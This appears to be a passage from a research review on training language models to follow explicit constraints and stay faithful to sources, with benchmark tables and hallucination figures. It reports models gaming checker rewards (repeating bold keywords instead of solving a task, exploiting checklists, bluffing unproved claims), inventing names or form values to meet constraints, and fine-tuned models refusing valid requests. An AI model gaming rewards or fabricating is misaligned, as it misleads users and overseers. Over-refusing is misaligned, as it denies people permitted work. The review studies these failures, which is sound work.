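Developers can use a program that checks constraints to build preference pairs for DPO, as well as to compute the reward in RLVR. They sample several answers to a prompt, run the checks, and pair an answer that passes with one that fails.

Suppose the library secretary asks for a summary in exactly three bullet points and at most 40 words. The four answers from the start of this account would do as follows if each constraint met earns 1 point:

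| Answer | Three bullets | Words | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, three bullets | Yes | 36 | 2 | +0.75 |
| Three bullets, names Helen Marsh | Yes | 36 | 2 | +0.75 |
| Accurate, four bullets | No | 41 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Paragraph, names Helen Marsh | No | 40 | 1 | −0.25 |

Two answers pass and two fail, which gives four possible pairs of a passing and a failing answer. In one pair, the preferred answer is the summary that invents Helen Marsh and the rejected answer is the accurate summary with four bullets. The last column shows how group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, would use the rewards. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, usually also dividing by the spread of the rewards, then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less. It reduces the probability of the accurate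 four-bullet summary most strongly, because the checker tests only the format.

Lambert and colleagues built some of their preference pairs without a checker. They took prompts that already had a good answer and asked GPT-4o to relax one of the constraints, for example by changing "exactly three bullet points" to "a few bullet points". The reply to the relaxed prompt served as the rejected answer to the original, so the two answers should differ mainly in whether they meet the constraint. Adding these pairs clearly raised the IFEval score.

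They also added constraints to ordinary prompts, collected four answers to each from various models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one. Checkers run on more than 66,000 such pairs found that only about 26,000 of the preferred answers met their constraints. In some cases perhaps none of the four answers did, but averaging the four ratings can also easily favor an answer that breaks a constraint. Most of these pairs were therefore not a reliable signal for training the model to follow constraints. Filtering them helped only slightly, as adding the 26,000 verified pairs raised the IFEval score by about a point.

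### Pairs against direct rewards

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* compares the two uses of a checker on the same prompts, with Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models as separate starting points. In the preference pairs, the preferred answer met every constraint and the rejected answer broke at least one.

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
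| SFT (72.8% and 20.7%) | DPO on checked pairs | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| SFT (72.8% and 20.7%) | GRPO with the checker as reward | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| DPO (81.1% and 25.5%) | DPO on checked pairs | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| DPO (81.1% and 25.5%) | GRPO with the checker as reward | 89.7% | 30.6% |

The final scores use strict scoring, while the starting IFEval scores match scores that Lambert and colleagues mostly describe as loose. The gains may therefore be slightly larger than they look, and the drop in the third row may not be real. From both starting points, training with direct rewards scored higher than training on pairs, by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by much less on IFBench.

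Part of the reason is that pairs are hard to build for difficult prompts. The researchers sampled answers from five models, and the best model met all the constraints on only 26% of prompts. Of the answers that met all their constraints, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% to prompts with five. If a model meets each constraint 60% of the time, independently, five answers to a prompt with one constraint will include both an answer that passes and one that fails 91% of the time. With five constraints, where passing means meeting all five, this falls to 33%. The pairs therefore come mostly from easy prompts. A reward that counts the constraints met can still score an answer that meets three out of five above one that meets two.

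Preference tuning before GRPO helped. After GRPO, the DPO model scored 89.7% and the SFT model scored 85.8%. Ettinger and colleagues likewise describe their preference stage as preparing the model for reinforcement learning. But a model can score high without preference tuning. When the researchers trained the Llama 3.1 base model directly with the checker reward, using a prompt format that encouraged written reasoning, it reached 88.2% on IFEval.

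### Constraints the model has not practised

The main experiment in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* trained Tülu 3's DPO model on a larger variety of prompts, covering IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench (the paper's introduction gives 45.9%). Training therefore improved performance on new constraints, though the model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts.

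The score rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting. The researchers had designed the training constraints to cover skills that models lacked, including copying, counting and formatting, and IFBench tests the same broad skills. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can transfer a skill to a new rule, but weaker evidence about requests unlike anything in its training.

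In variations on the experiment, training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better. Leaving out all length constraints, or all keyword constraints, lowered IFEval scores most, while leaving out rules about capital letters made little difference.

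Models trained directly from a base model did better on IFBench, reaching 54.1% with Llama 3.1 and 53.7% with Qwen2.5. The researchers credit the written reasoning they encouraged in these models. But they also allowed these models much longer outputs, and the starting models differed, so the comparison doesn't show that skipping SFT and preference tuning helps.

Artificial Analysis' removal of IFBench from its index in June 2026 suggests that newer models mostly no longer fail this way, at least when a prompt has only one or two constraints. How they improved is unclear because most of their developers don't publish scores by training stage.

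### When only the checker decides the reward

The model that gained 19 points on IFBench became worse at ordinary requests. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, which undid more than half of what DPO had added. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics changed by at most about 2 points, so the drop doesn't reflect a general loss of ability.

In one extreme example, a prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the problem. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate how well answers addressed each prompt with its constraints removed, and the trained model received lower ratings than the model before training. Some loss on this measure is unavoidable, since a recipe that never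 repeats a word will probably be worse, but the flower shop answer could have met every constraint and still solved the problem.

To correct this, the researchers brought preferences back in. If $V$ is the reward from the checker and $S$ is the score from a reward model trained on general preferences, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \leq 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

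The threshold of 7 was roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose a prompt has two constraints worth 1 point each. A string of keywords that meets both now gets 1.5 points instead of 2, and a good answer that meets both gets 3. A good answer that meets only one gets 2, so the rule protects quality because a good answer that breaks a constraint can score higher than a bad one that meets them all.

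| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Checker reward only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Checker and reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* calls the combination a good balance. The combination recovered most of the lost quality, but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Some of the difference may come from other training settings, such as fewer sampled answers per prompt, but adding a general preference reward still reduced the gains. A developer who cares more about exact limits than chat quality might reasonably choose a different balance.

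### Checklists against reward models

A program can't check whether an answer is polite or considers inflation. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) handles such requests by turning each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the checklists for 130,000 real user requests. It first saw answers of varying quality, so that its questions would cover the ways an answer might fail.

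The researchers then sampled two answers to each request from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The large model scored each answer on each checklist question from 0 to 100, repeating this 25 times to reduce noise. When a program could check a requirement exactly, the researchers averaged its result into the score. They combined the scores, weighted by importance, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. For comparison, they also built pairs using two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and using the same large model without a checklist.

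| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 75.0% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 36.2% |
| SFT on the large model's answers | 64.1% | 66.9% | 69.9% | 73.5% | 33.3% |
| DPO, Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 75.8% | 69.5% | 82.0% | 41.5% |
| DPO, ArmoRM reward model | 70.2% | 73.8% | 70.4% | 83.5% | 38.1% |
| DPO, judge without checklist | 68.9% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 76.1% | 33.4% |
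| DPO, checklist | 72.6% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 37.1% |

The IFEval and FollowBench columns here give the share of prompts with every constraint met, and the InFoBench column gives the share of requirements met. Only the checklist improved every measure, though its improvement on strict IFEval was negligible. The title's claim holds for constraints but not for general chat, where Skywork did better than the checklist.

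The Skywork row is the most informative about ordinary preferences. The model improved slightly on loose scoring but lost 4.5 points on strict scoring. The difference suggests that the model had learned to add introductory lines or bold type, which a reward model may well score highly but which may violate an exact instruction. The gap between the two scores also widened after training on checklists, so a checklist reduces this side effect but does not remove it.

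Skywork and ArmoRM were better than the checklists at picking the answers that people prefer in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but training with them did not teach models to follow constraints better. One example suggests why a list of questions helps. In response to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one reply was correct and the other was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave both replies 100 out of 100 without a checklist, but 95.2 and 0 with one.

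On FollowBench, the checklist method helped most with content constraints, raising the score from 60.0% to 66.4%, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. "Naming only people in the note" is this general kind of constraint. The scores by constraint type are noisy, however. Removing the programs from the checklist method cut the content score to 55.2%, even though programs can check few content constraints.

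Models can also exploit checklists. In early trials, they sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a question to every checklist about whether the response directly addresses the request. The method also takes a lot of compute, with grading the pairs taking about four days on eight powerful graphics processors.

*VerIF* (2025) combines program checks and a model judge in a reward for reinforcement learning. The model trained with both scored 84.5% on strict IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the program checks and 74.7% without the judge. Removing the judge surprisingly lowered the score even though programs score IFEval, which suggests that the two sources of reward support each other. On CFBench, a benchmark with a broader mix of constraints, removing the judge lowered the score from 72% to 59%, while removing the program checks made almost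 no difference.

### Many constraints, later turns and conflicting instructions

Adding constraints still lowers the chance of meeting them all. On FollowBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fully satisfied 87.4% of prompts with one added constraint but only 54.4% of prompts with five. Checklist training raised these figures to 88.6% and 61.8%, which reduced the drop from 33.0 to 26.8 percentage points.

At the hardest level, the untrained model met 79% of individual constraints and met all five in 54.4% of prompts. If its failures had been independent, it would have met all five in only 31% of prompts, so failures tend to cluster in the same prompts. A model may therefore meet all the constraints in a 20-constraint prompt more often than multiplying the individual success rates would suggest. IFBench stops at two constraints per prompt, so the good scores of 2026 don't show that newer models can reliably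 meet many constraints at once.

Conversations add another difficulty because the model has to keep following earlier instructions. The best model in *VerIF* scored 84.5% on IFEval but only 54.0% on the third turn of Multi-IF, which adds constraints from turn to turn. Multi-IF also covers several languages, which may also contribute to the gap.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* tests an easier kind of conversation, in which the user asks for an answer and then asks the model to rewrite it under a constraint. After training on single requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on IFBench constraints in this form and 45.9% when the constraint came with the original task. Editing a finished text to meet a constraint seems easier than meeting it while writing. Training on a mixture of single requests and conversations raised the scores to 72.9% for rewrites and 54.8% for single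 requests. The constraint is always in the latest message, so these tests don't show whether a model would still keep to three bullet points ten turns after the user asked for them.

Conflicting instructions are harder to train for because the developer must first decide which one takes priority. Suppose a company's system prompt limits replies to 100 words and a user asks for a 400-word letter. A checker based only on the user's message would reward the long letter, and one based only on the system prompt would reward the short one. The IFBench paper avoided such cases. It used a list of contradictory constraints to keep them out of the same training prompt, and it removed test prompts in which a model could satisfy either the task or the constraint but not both. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also means that neither the paper's training gains nor later high scores on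 IFBench are evidence about conflicts between system and user instructions.

### Models trained to reason at length

Two papers from May 2025 raised a different concern, that training a model to reason in writing can make it worse at following constraints. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) examines how reasoning can impair instruction-following in general. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) introduces MathIF, which adds user constraints to mathematics problems. It concludes that compliance often falls with longer reasoning and with training aimed at reasoning, whether by SFT or reinforcement learning. The paper describes this as a tension between a model's intelligence and its controllability.

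Scores published by Ettinger and colleagues for models with about 32 billion parameters show both the problem and an exception to it:

| Model | MATH | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.2% | 81.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 92.6% | 78.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95.4% | 86.5% | 37.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 96.2% | 93.8% | 68.1% |

The distilled DeepSeek model comes from the Qwen 2.5 family and learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It is much better at mathematics than Qwen's own assistant but scores 13 points lower on IFBench. Olmo 3.1 Think also reasons at length and has the highest scores in the table on all three tests. Its developers trained it to follow precise instructions, among other goals.

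The loss therefore seems to depend at least partly on what the training rewards. If the reward is for correct mathematics alone, keeping to a word limit earns nothing, and constraint-following may weaken as training goes on. A little of this training need not do harm, since the largest Tülu 3 model gained a point on IFEval after 75 steps on mathematics alone. The IFBench scores of the models trained directly from a base model suggest that written reasoning may even help when constraints are part of the reward. The models that saturated IFBench in 2026 also generally reason before they answer, so reasoning does not inevitably cause the loss, though some reasoning models may still show it.

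*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about the language, format or length of their reasoning. Every open model it tested, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell further on harder problems. IFEval and IFBench wouldn't reveal this, because they check the answer and not the reasoning before it. To improve compliance, the researchers tried fine-tuning on synthetic examples of compliant reasoning and having the model reason over several turns. Compliance would matter to a company that wants to inspect the reasoning in its own language, though it may not matter to a user who reads only the final summary.

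## Experiments in which obeying the instruction conflicts with the source

An explicit constraint sometimes requires more than the supplied text contains. The model then has to break the constraint or invent something, so training that improves constraint-following may harm faithfulness to the source, and vice versa. Experiments have found such losses, but many shrink or disappear when training covers both goals or when the answer format lets the model say what is missing.

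### Seven suppliers and a request for ten

Suppose a hospital buyer pastes in a report that names seven suppliers of surgical gloves, with the instruction "using only this report, list ten suppliers". The buyer plans to phone each company for a quote. A constraint checker counts the items in the list, and a faithfulness judge looks for claims that the report doesn't support. They would probably grade four possible answers like this:

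| Answer | Constraint checker | Faithfulness judge | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten names, three of them invented | Pass | Fail | Worst, because three of the companies don't exist |
| Seven names, no comment | Fail | Pass | Useful, but the model may have missed three |
| Seven names, and a sentence saying the report names no others | Fail | Probably pass | Best |
| A refusal to make the list | Fail | Pass, unless a filter removes it | Harmless but useless |

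The checker passes only the ten-name list, which is the answer the buyer would like least. If passing the checker were the only reward, GRPO would make only that list more probable. Adding a point for faithfulness doesn't help, because all four answers then score one point and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The conditional reward in *HARPO* would rank the ten-name list last because of its invented names, but it would need another criterion to favour the explanation over the refusal.

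The third answer only "probably" passes the faithfulness judge because some judges, like those in FACTS Grounding, must quote a supporting passage, and no single passage shows that a report names no other suppliers. A judge that applied this rule literally could mark the explanation as unsupported.

Researchers often remove impossible requests from constraint tests. *EIFBENCH* (2025) uses a model to check whether each constraint is feasible and to rewrite those that aren't. In its example, a description of summer scenery must include three similes instead of citing two academic papers. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) chooses constraints that a model can meet together. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) rejects, for example, a prompt that requires more sentences than its word limit allows. This makes sense for measuring skill, but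 the results can't show what a model does when the conflict remains.

Training rewards can have the same gap. For each constraint that a program can check, *Instructions are all you need* (2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if it meets the constraint and 0 otherwise. An answer that accurately explains why the model can't meet the constraint therefore gets no more reward than one that ignores it.

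### Training on one goal at a time

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow instructions and to stay faithful to a source, and measured how training for one goal affected the other. They trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, first on answering questions about a supplied text and summarizing it, and then on general instructions without a supplied text. They also trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model built from LLaMA-7B, on the tasks with a supplied text.

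An entailment model scored the faithfulness of summaries and full-sentence answers. A program checked whether the words in short extracted answers appeared in the supplied passages. GPT-4 rated answers to general instructions, so the "instruction-following" score measures how well an answer suits an open-ended request, not whether it keeps to a stated limit. Both training stages used SFT rather than preference tuning.

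Training on general instructions raised LLaMA's instruction score from 0.30 to 0.74 but lowered the faithfulness of its summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness fell much less for extracted answers. Longer answers explain only part of the drop, because faithfulness also fell substantially among answers no longer than the reference.

Conversely, training on supplied texts lowered Vicuna's instruction score by 38%. Answer length mattered here too. On one set of instructions, the score fell by 36.8% overall but by only 22.0% among answers whose length had hardly changed.

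| Training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness, extracted answers | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with a supplied text only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds of task, mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The last row shows the remedy that Wu and colleagues propose. The model trained on the mixture writes several answers to each prompt, automatic judges score them, and the model trains further on the best ones. This is close to preference tuning, since what the model learns depends on judgements of its own answers. The version in the table needed only 2,000 examples.

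In the third row, simply mixing the data recovered 26 of the 30 points lost on the instruction score and lowered faithfulness by at most 2 points. Most of the drop in the instruction score therefore came from training on one kind of task alone. Vicuna's starting score of 0.10 is a poor measure of how much it invented, because a correct paraphrase would fail the word-matching test.

Some of RESET's gain may come from how it was judged, since the entailment model that helped choose the training answers also graded the final model. Faithfulness rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on summaries not used in training, but the judge was the same. The method also scored each prompt for only one of faithfulness or instruction-following, so it didn't have to handle a case like the seven suppliers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two 7-billion-parameter models and had no human raters.

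### Short answers and confident users

A prompt can also change how often a finished model states falsehoods. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested this on 17 models in *Phare*. They work for Giskard, which DIGIT describes as a Paris-based AI testing firm and which therefore has a commercial interest in finding faults. Google DeepMind, whose models were among those tested, helped fund the work. The researchers published their code and part of the test data, so others can check the results.

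The brevity test used serious questions based on satirical articles. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. In a sample wrong answer, the model names Italy, cites *Le Monde* and describes a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders. When told in the system prompt to answer briefly, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse at resisting such misinformation, with drops of up to 20%.

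Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room to explain why a claim is false. But brevity conflicts with truth only when the correction needs a long explanation. "There is no such plan" is five words, and the judges also accepted an answer saying that the model knew of no such event. Phare's result also doesn't carry over to summaries, because its questions come with no source text. When Roit and colleagues rewarded faithfulness in news summaries, the more faithful summaries were shorter.

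In a second test, the user mentioned a false claim in a tone that was unsure ("Could it be true that…"), confident, or very confident ("I firmly believe that…"). A more confident tone made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting the claim, by up to 15%. Six models did significantly worse in both tests, which is about as many as chance would produce if the two weaknesses were unrelated. All three Claude models did worse with brevity prompts but showed no clear effect of tone, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern. The two effects may therefore have different causes.

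Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* suggests that the effect of tone could be a by-product of RLHF. Phare tested only finished models, so it can't show this. The evidence on how far preference tuning increases agreement with users is mixed. Phare also left out models that reason before answering. In a later round, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, newer models were not consistently better on the hallucination tests.

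### False premises and missing options

InstructGPT invented experts to explain the benefits of eating socks, but it may not have been able to tell that the premise was false. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested models on premises that contradicted facts they had demonstrably learned. Each request treated two names for the same drug as different drugs, as in "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". The models could match the names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 70B complied least often, but still with more than half.

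When the prompt told the models that they could reject a request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, while the Llama models' results hardly changed. When the prompt also reminded the models to recall the facts about the drugs first, both GPT models rejected 47 of 50 and gave the right reason.

Multiple-choice questions create a similar conflict when no option is right. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, asked models for simple sums, offered two wrong results, and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum anyway. They also compared some models at different stages of training:

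| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | not tested | 16% |

DeepSeekMath's whole loss came with instruction tuning, and the last stage reversed it. Qwen2-Math's finished model was far worse than its base model, but without a score for the middle stage, it is unclear which part of the training caused this. These are specialised mathematics models, so their last stage may have taught arithmetic more than agreeableness. The base models' high scores may not mean that they judged the instruction to be wrong, because a base model also passes if it ignores the instruction and continues the text with the correct sum.

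Again, the effect of permission to object varied widely between models. With a warning in the prompt that the right answer might be missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.1% to 99%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 0% to 0.9%. In the hardest version, the prompt included an instruction to choose an option even if both were wrong. Choosing one still counted as a failure, although it followed that instruction.

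*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that, at least for small models, written permission to abstain is unreliable when the supplied text is misleading. The paper's answer format allowed "abstain" whether or not the prompt explained when to use it.

### Forms with no place for "not stated"

Companies often have a model fill in a form, usually in JSON, for another program to read. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models a social-media post with the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies. The models had to describe people's reactions in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form with required fields that did not allow that answer. The table gives the share of answers with invented reactions for six of the models.

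| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Haiku and Opus scored low on the last form mainly because they refused to fill it in, Haiku in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. The 100% for GPT-5.5 is partly a result of the test's design, because if a required field for the crowd's mood accepts only moods, any model that completes the form counts as inventing. The comparison with the second form, where GPT-5.5 used the way out every time, is more informative.

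Usman also tested support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The form had no way to record that the customer's mood was unknown, and GPT-5.5 made one up in all 20 trials. But the form also required a quotation, in a field that accepts any text, and there the model wrote that none was available.

For smaller models, the form matters less than the paper claims. The nine open models invented reactions in 65% to 100% of their prose answers, and still did so in 60% to 100% of answers when given the option not to report one. An instruction not to infer sentiment worked well in prose but made no difference for four of six models when the fields were required, though with only ten trials each. Usman, an independent researcher working alone, used made-up posts and tickets, and the tools used to access the commercial models may add their own instructions.

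Refusing to fill in a form can also cause problems, because a program that expects JSON may stop with an error. On the support tickets, Opus instead returned valid JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". The receiving program would still have to recognise this response, but it could parse the reason.

Software and test rules can make the conflict worse. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, says that the model won't leave out a required field, so a developer who requires a field must also allow a value that means the information is missing. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models on filling in forms from images, tells them to enter the first allowed value when a required choice is missing and the form sets no default. If the choices for a customer's mood began with "satisfied", every customer of unknown mood would be recorded as satisfied. Le Jeune and colleagues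 similarly found that when models called software tools and the user had left out a required detail, the models tended to invent it instead of holding back the call.

Better forms are easy to design. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a study of hospital discharge notes, uses a prompt that instructs the model to prefer "not_documented" to a guess. *ExtractBench* (2026) also changes the scoring, counting a reported value that isn't in the source as a hallucination and an unreported value that is in the source as an omission. With a single accuracy score, a developer couldn't tell whether a model was inventing suppliers or overlooking them.

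### Training both goals together

Newer training methods also combine goals that can conflict. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to a supplied text. When the researchers rewarded the smallest Qwen3 model only for right answers, its answers improved but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised faithfulness and improved the answers further. Two models that had no part in the reward both gave higher faithfulness scores after this change, so the gain is unlikely to come just from fitting the grader used in training.

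*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) trains the two goals in sequence, first rewarding compliance with constraints that a program can check, then rewarding the use of evidence from long texts. It hypothesizes that following instructions well helps a model find the evidence, which would make the goals complementary. The training sequence alone doesn't establish this, or show whether the model keeps what it learned in the first stage after the second. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses rule-based rewards for faithfulness, so checkable rewards can apply to more than format.

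A further step is to reward the model for explaining that a request can't be met. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a closely related reward with small models and logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model can prove this by listing everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. In the glove example, the model would similarly list every supplier in the report to show that there are only seven.

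The reward deliberately pays $b$ points for claiming without proof that the conclusion follows, much as a count checker pays for ten names without reading the report. A correct proof that it doesn't follow earns $r$ points. If the model's proofs are right with probability $p$, honesty earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$, so honesty should survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For a starting model whose proofs were right 66% of the time, the reward for the honest answer must be at least 1.52 times the reward for the bluff. The full theory adds a term for puzzles where the unproved claim is true, because training on those also encourages the bluff.

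The simple rule worked well. No run that started above the threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing, and some runs just below it recovered because training improved the model's proofs. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker ended 68% to 85% honest. When the rewards were random but had the same average value, all four runs collapsed because better proofs earned no extra reward.

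Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also did harm. In a version with computer programs, the honest response to a faulty program was to show the bug, and a ratio of 3 led both models to call about half of the correct programs faulty. The safest reward scheme in the logic puzzles gave no reward for unproved claims, and those runs stayed at least 90% honest. A developer could do the same for the supplier list by checking each name against the report. The size of the rewards matters more when no such check exists, as with a claim that a program has no bugs.

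### Which conflicts are real

If an instruction asks for ten names and the source report contains only seven, no training can make a ten-name answer faithful to the report. Whether the model invents the other three depends on whether the scoring accepts a list of seven. The same is true when a required field has no allowed value for missing information. By contrast, the losses in *Dancing in Chains* came mostly from training, because mixing the data removed most of them.

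A model trained to object to impossible requests will also turn down some valid ones as long as it can't reliably tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 300 false requests paired with clear rejections. On new false requests about cancer drugs, its rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%. But it complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with only 12. Chen and colleagues say this isn't over-rejection, because the models explained themselves and mostly still complied, but users whose valid requests were turned down might disagree.

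The number of valid requests refused for each false one caught depends on how common false requests are. If 50 of 1,000 requests have a false premise, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini would catch all 50 instead of 6, but at its measured rate it would also refuse about 238 of the 950 valid ones. That rate comes from only 20 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Even at 11%, the model would refuse about two valid requests for every false one it caught.

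## Observation of deployed models in 2025 and 2026

Comparing hallucination rates between two releases does not isolate the effect of preference tuning, because developers change the raw training data, model size, amount of reasoning, access to web search and later training stages together, and seldom publish a score for each change. At launch, GPT-5 combined a fast model and a reasoning model, with a router that chose between them for each request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a later model, describes improvements to the model's alignment at every step from the mix of raw training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Release figures can still show whether assistants hallucinate less than before, and on which tasks, though most come from the companies that sell the models.

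### Answering from memory

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 16 April 2025) reports that both reasoning models hallucinated more than o1, an earlier reasoning model. The difference was largest on PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, gives new results on SimpleQA, the set of short questions with undisputed answers. In this table, "no answer" is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

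| Test and date of card | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, April | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, April | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, April | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, April | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, April | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, April | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| SimpleQA, August | o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, August | GPT-5, reasoning | 55% | 40% | 5% |
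| SimpleQA, August | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA, August | GPT-5, small reasoning | 22% | 26% | 52% |

For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI says this is because o3 makes more claims overall, but that explains only part of the result, since 36% of the answers o3 attempted were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less, but wrote that the cause of o3's result needed more research. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers could have this effect, because it makes guessing worthwhile, but OpenAI's system card doesn't test that explanation.

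Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found the rise interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He noted that OpenAI did not seem to have shared further details of PersonQA. On SimpleQA, which outsiders can inspect, o3's share of wrong answers was only 7 percentage points above o1's.

The August fall in wrong answers is clearest in the small models. GPT-5's small reasoning model answered slightly fewer questions correctly on this test than o4-mini, but it declined to answer 52% of them, compared with 1% for o4-mini, and answered 26% wrongly, compared with 75%. Kalai and colleagues use this pair to argue against ranking models by accuracy, which would put o4-mini first. GPT-5's full-size reasoning model declined only 5% of the questions and improved much less on o3.

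The two cards also give different scores for the same models. o3 was wrong on 51% of SimpleQA questions in the April card and 46% in the August card, perhaps because OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of its live models. This 5-point difference is almost as large as GPT-5's 6-point improvement over o3.

### With search on

ChatGPT can search the web by default, so scores from memory don't describe what most of its users see. OpenAI therefore also tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A grading model, itself able to search, picked out the factual claims in each answer and marked the errors. The values come from the chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

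| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The reasoning model's answers contained slightly fewer correct claims than o3's, but on these figures incorrect claims per answer fell from about 1.1 to 0.3. That drop is far too large for shorter answers to explain.

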